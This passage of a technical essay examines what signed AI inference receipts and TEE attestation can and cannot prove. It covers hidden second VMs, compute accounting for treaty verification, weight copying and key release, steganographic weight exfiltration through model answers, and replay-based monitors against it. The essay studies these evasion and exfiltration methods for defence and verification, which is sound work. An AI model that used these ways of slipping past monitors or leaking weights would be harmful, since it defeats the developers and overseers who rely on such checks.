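Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU is in confidential mode. The same rule applies to readers, who should not infer that mode from a receipt even when every measurement has matched. The receipt also doesn't cover the GPU's identity or the protection of its memory. A later version might combine the evidence from the CPU and the GPU in one signed object.

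Until then, the measured software has to link the CPU's and GPU's attestations. According to Gloria Z, the first program to run after startup in Tinfoil's design requests the GPU's attestation and adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs. A verifier who has audited that program can conclude that the CPU's TEE checked a GPU.

This link is only as trustworthy as the CPU's report. SecurityWeek quotes the *TEE.fail* researchers as saying that the confidential virtual machine is the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's GPU protection. Once they could sign false CPU reports, they passed off a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software inside TDX. One of these, a front end for language models, passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workload ran without any TEE protection.

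Outsiders also know less about the GPU side. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before testing whether data stays protected as it moves between the CPU and GPU. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

### What happens to receipts already issued

A receipt that passes every check when the hospital receives it can look doubtful a year later. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out instructions. The flaw (CVE-2024-56161), which existed before it was published, could let an attacker load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP.

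Suppose a clinic has a receipt from November 2024 that came from an affected machine. The discovery of the flaw doesn't make the receipt false or its signature invalid. But a host that kept a machine on the old firmware might now use the flaw to forge a receipt dated November 2024, along with a report listing the firmware version normal for that month. An inspector who sees only a receipt and its report can't tell whether the receipt is genuine or was forged later.

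An outside timestamp largely solves this. If the clinic sent the receipt's hash to a public log in November 2024, a forger would have needed to know about the flaw before it was published. Tsyrulnikov notes that such a log proves only that the receipt existed by then, not when the model ran, but this is enough to rule out later forgery.

His draft has no mechanism for revoking receipts when a platform turns out to be compromised and leaves this to the software that checks attestation reports. Someone therefore has to work out which receipts a new discovery affects:

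| What comes to light | Receipts in doubt | What could still support them |
|---|---|---|
| A server release signs wrong hashes | All receipts with that release's measurements | Recomputation of the recorded requests |
| An intruder copied a receipt key | All receipts that the key can verify | An outside timestamp from before the theft |
| A firmware version has a serious flaw | All receipts whose reports list that version | An outside timestamp from before anyone could have exploited the flaw |
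| Somebody obtained a chip's attestation key | All receipts whose reports rely on that chip | An outside timestamp from before the key leaked, if anyone knows when that was |

The hospital should also save what it used to check the report. On Intel TDX, the report hash in the receipt covers the report but not the vendor's certificates, the list of revoked certificates or Intel's statement of which firmware was current. If the hospital keeps dated copies of these, it can show an inspector that the machine's certificates and firmware were acceptable when the pharmacist asked the question. If it keeps only the receipt and the report, the inspector has to use the versions in force at the time of the inspection, and the machine may then count as out of date.

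## Why signed responses do not limit other computation on the host

The hospital has receipts for the answers it received. A regulator may want to check a claim about the whole host, for example that the host trained no new model last month, or that all its GPUs served approved models. The receipts cannot support such a claim, even if the chip is sound, the keys are secret and the server software works as specified.

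### Two hosts with the same receipts

Suppose host A and host B each own an eight-GPU machine and run the same attested server inside a CVM. Both answer the pharmacist's question with the genuine 70-billion-parameter model and return a genuine receipt. Host A runs nothing else, but host B also runs a model that no regulator has approved, in a second virtual machine on the same hardware with no signing software.

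The server on host B reads the same weights, receives the same prompt and fills in the same fields as the server on host A. None of those fields depends on the second virtual machine. Neither does the attestation report, which covers only what started inside the first one. An inspector who collects every receipt and report therefore has the same evidence about both hosts. If $E$ is that evidence, then for any check $T$ the inspector applies to it,

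$$\Pr[T(E)\ \text{raises an alarm} \mid A] = \Pr[T(E)\ \text{raises an alarm} \mid B]$$

A check that flagged host B 90% of the time would also flag host A 90% of the time. Auditing the server's source code doesn't distinguish them either, because both hosts run the same correct code.

The hypervisor can start a second CVM that uses a different model or bypasses all monitoring, and neither CVM has information about the other. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in plans to govern AI through attested servers. The isolation that prevents the host from reading the pharmacist's conversation also prevents the first CVM from detecting the second. Host B could also sign receipts in the second CVM and never show them to anyone.

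A second virtual machine could slow the first one down if both compete for the same GPU, and the receipts' running times would show the delay. But answers are slow for many harmless reasons, and host B can avoid the delay by using GPUs or hours that the hospital's server doesn't need. The argument only requires that host B can run other computation without changing the receipts, and a spare machine in another room is enough for that.

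### When the attested code does see everything

The argument depends only on the attested code not observing the rest of the machine. This holds for CVMs by design, because they leave the host in control of the hypervisor. That would change if the attested code decided what else could run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an arrangement for AI chips. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only system software signed by an approved party. If nobody can switch secure boot off, the approved software runs beneath every workload on the chip and can sign a certificate for each one. Host B's second job would then have a certificate too.

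Secure boot is hard to make permanent because hardware often has an option to disable it. The team suggests a firmware update that removes the option, or a counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip spends without approved firmware. They doubt that the security features in 2025 chips, or in the next generation, are robust enough for this. Retrofitting may not be possible, and they estimate that replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even then, the premise would fail only for chips that have the new protection.

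### Counting receipts

A gap in the receipt counter suggests a missing receipt, but Tsyrulnikov's draft warns that a sequence without gaps does not prove that the host handed over every receipt. If the server signed 500 receipts and the host hands over only the first 400, the sequence has no gap. The draft also lets a service put the same number in every receipt, because a real counter helps outsiders link one customer's activity to another's.

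A second CVM has its own signing key and its own counter. However many responses it signs, the first CVM's sequence stays complete.

Publishing receipts in a log doesn't solve this, since the log doesn't show whether the host withheld any. Tsyrulnikov lists rules that a service could add, such as mandatory submission, a list of all the receipts in each session, or customers who insist on proof that the log contains their receipt. The last is the most useful because customers enforce it and have no reason to help the host hide anything. If every customer refused answers without such proof, the log would cover every answer the host sold. But training runs and models used only by the host's staff have no outside customers to insist on proof.

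Baker and colleagues propose keeping a count of certificates in secure storage on the chip, where the host can't reset it. The approved system software would report the count together with the inspector's nonce. This would cover every workload on the chip, but it depends on the same permanent secure boot.

### Running time and memory

Two fields in Tsyrulnikov's receipts, running time and peak memory, look more promising because they concern resources. The draft classifies both as informational. Its sample receipt lists a running time of 77 milliseconds and a peak memory of 0 MB, and it passes all four layers of checks.

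Accurate values wouldn't reveal the second virtual machine either, because they cover only the attested workload. They are also hard to add up, because an inference server works on many requests at once. If it processes 100 requests together for 10 seconds, the running times on the receipts total 1,000 seconds. An inspector who relied on that total might conclude that the GPUs were busy all day when they were idle most of it.

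### Giving one CVM the whole GPU

A better remedy within one machine is to give the attested CVM exclusive use of the GPUs. Suppose the measured software checks each GPU's attestation report, records which GPUs they are, and does not start unless it controls all eight. An auditor who has read that software can conclude that no other virtual machine was using those GPUs at the time of the check. The host also can't use them for anything the software doesn't allow.

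This conclusion holds only while the evidence is fresh. If the measured software checks the GPUs only at startup, the host can shut down the CVM after the last question of the evening, give the GPUs to another virtual machine overnight, and start a new attested CVM in the morning. Both startup reports would be genuine. The receipts would show no questions overnight, which is normal for a hospital pharmacy.

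An inspector can shorten this window by requesting new evidence at random times. Suppose requests arrive at random, once an hour on average, and a missing answer counts as a violation. The probability that a diversion lasting $t$ hours falls between two requests is

$$P = e^{-t}$$

An eight-hour diversion goes undetected about 0.03% of the time, but a ten-minute one about 85%. Honest machines also go offline for repairs, so the inspector would need a way to tell a broken server from a diverted one. Baker and colleagues add that random queries needing a quick answer may not work in a data centre kept disconnected from the outside for security.

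Exclusive use also covers only the GPUs on the list. A ninth GPU in the next rack is unaffected.

### Attesting every chip

Attestation could be extended by requiring every chip in the data centre to attest that it runs approved software. Gloria Z thinks this might give a complete picture of one facility, but the inspector would first need a list of the chips. Attestation can't produce that list, because a chip that never sends a report leaves the same evidence as one that doesn't exist.

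*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could build a chip register. Operators would record each chip they own and its location, and update the entry when they sell it. Inspectors would count the chips and match their unique identifiers to the register. Cameras and monitored exits would show whether any chips left. Scher and Thiergart rate a register as highly feasible within a year, but it requires physical access, which attestation was partly meant to avoid.

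A register for one building isn't enough, because the host may own another. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, since few companies can make the chips. They also expect that developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run over many sites. Several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

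Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places, and the response time would limit how far away a chip could be. This saves visits, but it fails if anyone extracts the chip's private key, because another machine can then answer in its place.

Unlisted chips can also work alongside listed ones. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster with both compliant and non-compliant chips. The non-compliant chips can exchange data without logging it, and a non-compliant CPU can send a compliant GPU instructions that appear in no log. Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip require a certificate from its neighbours before working with them, or that the main CPU's certificate list every chip in the cluster. An inspector would then see any unexpected addition.

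### How much of the hospital's machine the receipts explain

Receipts can't rule out other work, but an inspector might be able to estimate how much other work was possible. Compute accounting does this by comparing the computation a host has declared with the computation its chips could have done. If the two are close, the chips had little capacity left for anything else.

Take the hospital's eight GPUs at a nominal $10^{15}$ operations a second each, a round figure that Gloria Z also uses. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), or $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations. Suppose the server handles 10,000 tokens a second for all its customers. The share of nominal capacity that this work explains is

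$$\frac{10^{4} \times 1.4 \times 10^{11}}{8 \times 10^{15}} = 0.175$$

The signed responses therefore account for 17.5% of the machine's nominal capacity. The receipts contain hashes but no token counts, so even to calculate this figure, the inspector would have to collect the texts from the customers and count the tokens.

Host B cannot use all of the other 82.5%. A GPU reaches its nominal speed only if it always has numbers ready to multiply. When a model generates text, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for the GPU to read the weights from its memory, which it must do at every step. They also wait for data from other GPUs and for new requests. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip can use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its nominal speed, depending on the workload, hardware and implementation. An honest host could therefore be fully occupied at 17.5%.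 A second virtual machine on the same GPUs would compete for the same memory bandwidth.

Baker and colleagues give a formula that takes this into account. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and $u$ is the highest utilisation that the inspector believes the declared work could reach:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{nominal operations per chip-hour} \times u}$$

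In a day, the server performs $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ declared operations, and the eight GPUs have 192 chip-hours. The result depends heavily on $u$:

| Assumed utilisation $u$ | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34 | 158 |
| 50% | 67 | 125 |
| 25% | 134 | 58 |
| 17.5% | 192 | 0 |

If the inspector assumes $u$ is 17.5% and the host can reach 35%, the host gains 96 hidden chip-hours a day and the accounts still balance. Baker and colleagues therefore advise choosing a high value, but an honest host that falls short of it can't explain all its chip-hours. They suggest basing $u$ on what similar systems achieve in practice and helping honest hosts reach it.

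The host can also do less work than an inspector would estimate from the texts. If a thousand prompts begin with the same long passage, a server can process that passage once and reuse the result, but an inspector who counts tokens would assume the server processed it a thousand times. Measurements of power and network traffic could reduce these errors, but the receipts don't include them.

### One per cent of a large data centre

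The same arithmetic is more worrying for a large host. Gloria Z, who wrote her post on a fellowship in technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs in which every GPU appears to be busy with approved work. She estimates that if 1% of the capacity went elsewhere, it would reach $10^{24}$ operations in about 100 days. That total is the "strict threshold" in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. At $10^{15}$ operations a second per GPU, the exact figure is

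$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

Her estimate, which she calls rough, is about right. It assumes that the hidden GPUs run at full speed, but Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches around 50% of nominal speed. At that rate, the hidden work would take 231 days, or 46 days if the host diverted 5% of the capacity.

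To rule out $10^{24}$ hidden operations over a year in this data centre, an inspector could leave at most 0.32% of nominal capacity unexplained, or 0.63% if hidden work runs at half speed. In the hospital example, the receipts left 82.5% unexplained. Better estimates of utilisation would reduce that figure a lot, but I doubt they could reduce it a hundredfold.

The threshold matters much less for a small host. Even if the hospital's machine could use all its unexplained capacity, it would take almost five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. But other forbidden work, such as hidden fine-tuning, can need far less computation.

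Chips missing from the register have the same effect as diverted ones. A hundred unlisted GPUs next to 10,000 listed ones also add 1%, and even a full accounting of the listed GPUs would not reveal them.

### Accuracy, policy adherence and completeness

Gloria Z imagines a company that declares all its workloads in a log. Each entry might state when a server produced an output, from which input and with which model, with hashes in place of the private data. She divides checking the declaration into accuracy, policy adherence and completeness. Baker and colleagues divide it in a similar way, but distinguish between hidden use of known chips and use of hidden chips.

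| What the inspector checks | Question | What receipts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did each declared workload happen as stated? | Evidence of the model files, input and output, if the six assumptions hold; no reliable evidence of the computation used |
| Policy adherence | Did each declared workload follow the rules? | Evidence that an approved model or a required filter was in place, after an audit of the measured code |
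| Completeness, known chips | Did the listed chips do anything else? | Nothing about work outside the attested software |
| Completeness, hidden chips | Does the host have chips that it hasn't listed? | Nothing |

Receipts help only partly with the first two rows, accuracy and policy adherence. Accuracy covers the amount of computation as well as the model's identity. A host that wants to hide other work has a reason to overstate how much computation its declared work needed, and a correct weight hash doesn't expose that. Policy adherence may also depend on facts that no receipt contains, such as whether the approved model is safe.

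A scheme that checks only these two rows is easy to evade. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational violator will attack that part. Even if receipts would expose 95% of false entries in the log, a host could keep the log accurate and run a forbidden model in the second virtual machine.

Completeness is harder because it requires proving a negative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the basic difficulties of the field. One receipt can support the claim that the host used a certain model to answer the pharmacist's question, but to support the claim that it used no other model, the inspector has to account for every chip during the whole period.

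Not every user needs to know what else the host computes. The hospital wants to know which model answered its questions, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier with only positive claims to check can skip some of the work. Verifying a treaty that limits training requires that work. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified with what existed when they wrote, but could be after five years of serious effort. One proposed scheme would require special verification hardware inside data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run the tests.

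## Copying the weights

If someone at the host copies the model, the original files don't change, so the server still reports the same weight hash and signs receipts that pass every check the hospital runs. The copy has the same hash, and the hash contains no information about how many copies exist or where they are.

Copying is also quick. The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link carries in 112 seconds. A four-bit version takes 28 seconds. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that thieves can shrink the files further because they can accept decompression too slow for a running service. The attested server can keep running while somebody copies its files, so asking for fresh attestation at random times doesn't help detect the theft.

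Whether anything prevents copying depends mostly on who can read the weights.

### When the host can read the weights

In the hospital's case, the host downloaded the model and keeps it on its own disk. The CVM protects the weights only after they enter its memory. Block-by-block checks such as Tinfoil's don't change this, because the host can still read the blocks unless somebody has encrypted them.

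Copying hardly matters for an open model, because anyone can download the weights. It matters if a developer licenses secret weights to a host for use on eight GPUs and the host quietly installs them on eighty. It also matters if the developer is the host and an inspector wants to know whether it sent the model abroad. The claim that no other copy exists is host-wide, and the receipts would be identical whether it was true or false.

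Secret weights usually exist unencrypted before deployment because training produces them that way, and copies may remain in backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies for the most sensitive models. The developer can destroy the unencrypted copy once an encrypted one exists, or train inside a TEE so that even the developer never has access to the weights. An outsider would struggle to confirm that every unencrypted copy was destroyed, since a file missing from one disk could still be on another.

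### Releasing the key only to attested software

A developer that doesn't trust the host can keep the weights $W$ encrypted and control who gets the key $k$. Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline the procedure:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage. A key management service, which holds keys and decides who may use them, keeps $k$.
2. The TEE starts, generates a temporary key pair, and sends the service an attestation report that contains the public key $pk$.
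3. The service checks the report and its measurements, encrypts $k$ with $pk$, and returns the result.
4. The TEE recovers $k$ with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The host stores $\mathrm{Enc}_k(W)$ and relays $\mathrm{Enc}_{pk}(k)$, but can decrypt neither. Schnabl and colleagues have the developer, rather than a separate service, check the TEE's report before encrypting the model.

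Encrypting the weights and decrypting them only inside a TEE prevents the host from copying usable weights, as long as the TEE isn't breached and the code inside it is sound. Signing responses doesn't contribute to this. A service that signs every response but leaves its weights unencrypted doesn't have this protection. A receipt doesn't show the conditions under which the developer released the key, or which other software received it.

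To audit the code for copying risks, the auditor has to look for any way decrypted weights could leak, such as through a log, a debugging feature or an unnecessary open port. The audit for receipts instead checks whether the server records true hashes. If the host builds the software alone, the developer can't be sure that the host didn't add a function that exports the weights.

#### Where the key service runs

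| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account with the cloud provider that hosts the model | Built-in support for checking attestation | Whoever takes over the account, or the provider itself, can change the access rules and decrypt the weights |
| The developer's own machine | The provider can't change the rules | The developer has to build a secure service, validate reports correctly and protect an outside connection |
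| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, especially if the TEE has no storage that survives a restart |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights that in effect requires the last option for models that state-backed attackers might try to steal. The report also requires TEEs that protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise that protection, so a CVM in a hostile host's building may not qualify.

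#### How the protection can fail

A mistake in key release does more harm than a mistake in checking receipts, where a forgery misleads a hospital about one answer. If the key service accepts a single forged attestation report, it can release the key to the whole model, and the developer can't take it back.

An attacker may not need to forge a report. If an old release with a known flaw is still on the approved list, it passes attestation with a genuine report, and the attacker can then exploit the flaw to read the weights. A TEE running in debug mode poses a similar risk if the key service accepts it.

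An attacker can also steal the encrypted files now and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to weaken. Changing the key later doesn't protect files already stolen.

The key service should log every release of the key, and for very sensitive models the developer can keep the service offline except when a server needs to start. The log is better evidence about copies than any receipt because it lists which software received the key and when, though it can't cover copies made before encryption.

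Some designs attach an ordinary GPU to a protected CPU, and the weights then travel to the GPU unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight". If the GPU has its own confidential mode, the developer could release the key directly to it, so that no software on the CPU handles readable weights.

### Hidden data in signed responses

An intruder may take control of the server after the key has been released correctly, or the audit may have missed a flaw. Even if the operator has locked down the disk and the network, the server still has to send text to its users, and software that controls which words the model produces can hide data for an accomplice in an ordinary-looking answer. The response hash covers that text like any other, so when the hospital recomputes the hash and finds a match, it confirms that the text arrived unchanged but doesn't detect the hidden data.

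One defence is to cap the total data that leaves the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 GB goes out, nobody can steal more than 10 GB by any method. The cap has to leave room for the answers, but text compresses much better than weights do, so an operator could compress the answers and set a lower cap. The paper also suggests that the most capable models might send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

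How serious this is depends on traffic. A token that an attacker can choose freely from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits. The hospital's server produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its customers, so moving 140 GB through its answers would take

$$\frac{1.12 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{17 \times 10^{4}\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 76\ \text{days}$$

and every answer in that time would be gibberish. A thief with access to the network link needs two minutes. The text channel is mainly a worry for very large services that guard their other exits well.

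### Replaying responses on a trusted server

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues worked out how much data such a service could lose through its answers, and how to reduce the loss. They assume that the attacker fully controls the inference server and has an outside accomplice who can send any request. The defender has a separate verification server with its own trusted copy of the model, and a tamper-proof log of every request, response and random seed. The attacker can't choose the seeds or predict which responses the defender will check. The team also assumes that data can leave the server only through the channel that carries the answers.

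The verification server replays a logged response, which is a form of recomputation. It relies on the fact that word selection is nearly predictable once the seed is fixed. A common sampling method adds a random number $g_i$, derived from the seed, to each candidate token's score $l_i$, and picks the highest total:

$$Y^* = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{l_i}{T} + g_i \right)$$

The verifier computes the same scores and the same random numbers, so it should get the same token. Rinberg and colleagues report that more than 98% of tokens match. The rest differ because GPUs add numbers in varying orders and round them slightly differently, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal totals.

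An honest mismatch should therefore be a near-tie. For each token, the team estimates how likely the honest server was to produce it, given the seed and ordinary numerical noise. They call this the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, give a simple form of the score:

$$s = \ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

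Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the winning total and the total of the token the server sent, $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the server sent the winning token, $\Delta = 0$ and the score is at its maximum, −0.69.

In the earlier example, "interact" scores 2 and "are" scores 1 at a temperature of 1. If the seed adds 0.3 to "interact" and 0.9 to "are", the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so "interact" is chosen. With $\sigma = 1$, a server that sent "are" instead would get a score of −0.95, which is unremarkable. A server that sent a word with a total of −2.7 would get −8.5, well below a threshold of −5.

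*DiFR* (2025), a parallel paper with some of the same authors, uses the same kind of comparison to find faulty or altered model serving. It reports that converting the gap into a likelihood works only modestly better than using the gap directly.

The score alone was imperfect because about 0.1% of honest tokens from one model, Qwen3-30B, got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, the token's rank in the model's raw scores before any random numbers are applied. They class a token as safe if its score is good, suspicious if its score is bad but it ranks near the top, and dangerous if its score is bad and it ranks lower.

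Checking a response takes less compute than generating it because the verifier can process the finished text in one pass, with an estimated three to five times the throughput of writing it word by word. It can also check only a random sample. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Receipts in Tsyrulnikov's format would supply only part of what this scheme needs, because the verifier also needs the seed and the full text. The receipts may also be untrustworthy, because an attacker who controls the inference server may control the key that signs them. A gateway in its own TEE, such as Phala's, would be a better place to record what leaves the server.

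### The 0.5% bound

Hidden data needs choice. If the verifier would accept only one token at a certain position, that position carries nothing. If it would accept two, the position carries at most one bit. Let $A_t$ be the set of acceptable tokens at position $t$. A response that avoids detection can then carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \ \text{bits}$$

This limit holds for any encoding, which is the main attraction of the approach. The team measured the sets on answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 real chat prompts, using four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B, the method cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the maximum, a slowdown of at least 200 times, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

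The units in the paper's examples need some care. One example describes a service that sends 1 TB of text a day and says the method cuts the attacker's share to 5 GB, so that stealing a 1 TB model would take 200 days instead of one. But a token is about four bytes of English text and can carry only about two bytes of hidden data. A terabyte of text is roughly 250 billion tokens, so even an attacker who sent pure gibberish would move about 530 GB a day. The theft would then take about 1.9 days without checking and 376 with it. The ratio is still 200, and these figures agree with the paper's statement that a two-day theft would take over a year. Another example gives the model's size as "1000Gb" and calculates 1.25 days at 800 GB a day, which is correct only if the size is in gigabytes. A thousand gigabits would take less than four hours.

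A bigger reservation is that the factor of 200 is relative to an attacker who can send any token at all, and a simple filter would catch the resulting gibberish. The bound is half a per cent of 17 bits, or 0.085 bits per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues later tested an attack that keeps the text plausible, and it carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token without a verifier. The bound improves on that by a factor of roughly one to two. A bolder attacker facing no verifier could send more, so the practical gain is probably between two and 200.

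The team also used ordinary prompts in its measurements, but the accomplice would choose prompts that leave the model as much freedom as possible. Rinberg and colleagues say they don't know how much this would raise the limit. Commercial services may also be noisier than the test machines. When the team sent GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the texts split into two continuations at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a model they ran themselves.

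The paper derives tighter limits for an attacker whose accomplice doesn't know the seed. If 2% of positions allow two tokens, one of these limits comes to about 0.02 bits per token. Another is meant to be even stricter, but its printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same values, so it probably contains a mistake.

### Adding up evidence across responses

The false-alarm rate of 0.01% is per token, so an honest response of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of containing a flagged one. A service that sends 250 billion tokens a day would get 25 million flags. Rinberg and colleagues left it to the operator to decide how to combine the flags.

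Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues fill that gap with a running total that an operator can check after every response. For each response, the monitor applies seven yes-or-no tests, such as whether the response contains a mismatch at a position where the top two totals were far apart. Trusted traffic shows how often honest responses trigger each test, and the monitor uses a cautious upper estimate $q$ of that rate. The evidence for each test starts at 1, and every response multiplies it by

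$$1 + \lambda (a - q)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the response triggered the test and 0 if it did not. The monitor sets the stake $\lambda$ before it sees the response.

Suppose $q$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 5. A response that triggers the test multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and any other response halves it. For an honest server, the average factor is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the evidence does not grow on average. If a server triggers the test more often, the evidence grows quickly. The monitor averages the evidence from the seven tests and raises the alarm at 200. An honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching that level, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. The team allows another 0.5% for errors in estimating $q$, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

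They tested two attackers on four models. The weaker one controls the model's choice of words but doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which positions are near-ties. The monitor caught it in all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. The older method, set to alarm at the first dangerous token, missed this attacker every time and raised false alarms on every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed that alarm rule, so the comparison is a little unfair.

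The stronger attacker knows the seed and alters the text only where noise from an honest server could have produced the same change. The last three columns, one for each intensity, give the hidden bits per token, followed by the share of streams the monitor caught within 250 responses.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.007: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
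| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The monitor did badly on the two models that had the most mismatches even without an attack, because the attacker's changes resemble these mismatches. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and tiny rounding differences may change which sub-networks are used. The team cautions that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

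At 0.030 bits per token, the hospital's server would need more than a century to leak its 140 GB of weights. A service that produces 250 billion tokens a day would need about five months if nobody noticed the leak, and a test of 250 responses can't establish whether it would go unnoticed that long. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only that key, which is a strong reason to keep it out of reach of the software that writes the answers.

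The 1% guarantee also depends on conditions that an attacker might disturb. The estimate of honest behaviour holds only for the same model, hardware and mix of prompts, and an accomplice can change the mix. The operator also needs a period when it knows the server was clean. The simulated streams all reuse one pool of 250 responses per setting, so they show little about how the monitor would perform on another service. However, both tested attacks require the accomplice to see the probabilities of the top candidate tokens, which several commercial APIs don't provide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that withholding these probabilities blocks their version of the attack but not the channel itself.

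### Copies that never pass through the responses

The methods in both papers check only the text sent to users, so they miss anyone who copies the files from a disk, takes a backup, uses a developer's account or sends the weights over another network link. Rinberg and colleagues list these routes and recommend separate defences for them, including limits on all outgoing data and close control of who can reach the model files. Their bound also doesn't cover signals hidden in the timing of replies, or distillation, in which a customer trains a new model on many genuine answers. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, and every answer passes the replay.

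The verification server holds a full copy of the model, so someone could also steal the weights from there. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking everything the server sends out except its verdicts.

Replay is also designed for an owner defending against an intruder. A host that can read the weights and wants to copy them has no reason to hide them in the model's answers, because it could send the files over its own network. An inspector who suspects the host would have to monitor the storage, the people with access and every outgoing link, for instance with network taps. Even then, the inspector would have no evidence about a copy sent out before the monitoring began.

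## Fine-tuning that leaves no trace in the signatures

A host that can read the weights can also train them further. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a way of answering. The training software reads the weight files, adjusts the numbers in memory and saves the result as new files with a new hash, $w'$. The original files still have the hash $w$, so the hospital's server continues to sign accurate receipts that contain $w$.

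The new hash appears in a receipt only if a server that signs responses uses the new model to answer a request. The host can easily avoid this by using the model internally, selling access through an ordinary API without receipts, or keeping the files for later. The hospital's evidence is the same whether or not the second model exists.

A receipt that contains the hash of $w'$ doesn't show where the model came from, because that hash has no visible relation to the hash of the original weights. Researchers can test whether one model derives from another, but *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) notes that this requires access to both models. An inspector who doesn't know that the second model exists can't request access to it.

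### Half an hour on eight GPUs

The usual estimate of the computation needed for training is

$$C = 6NT$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company, shows where the six comes from. Take a layer with an $N_l \times N_l$ weight matrix. For each token, full fine-tuning does three things of equal size, while training a LoRA adapter of rank $R$ (the width of its two thin matrices) nearly avoids the third:

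| Step | Full fine-tuning | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the layer's output | $N_l^2$ | $N_l^2$ |
| Work out how the error depends on the layer's input | $N_l^2$ | $N_l^2$ |
| Work out how the error depends on each trained weight | $N_l^2$ | Small |
| Total multiply-adds | $3N_l^2$ | $2N_l^2 + 6N_lR$ |

Training takes six operations per parameter per token, counting each multiply-add as two. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much compute.

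Suppose the host fine-tunes the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, or 50,000 exchanges of 200 tokens each. One pass over the data takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

Assuming about $10^{15}$ operations per second per GPU and 30% efficiency, the eight GPUs need about 1,750 seconds, or 29 minutes. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives 1.2 times as many operations for Llama 2 70B, which would raise the time to 35 minutes.

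Training an adapter takes less time than full fine-tuning. With a matrix 8,192 numbers wide and a rank of 16, the run needs about 67% of the operations of full fine-tuning, which takes about 20 minutes. The adapter itself accounts for under 1% of the run's work. The rest comes from the frozen weights, which still have to process every token and pass the error back.

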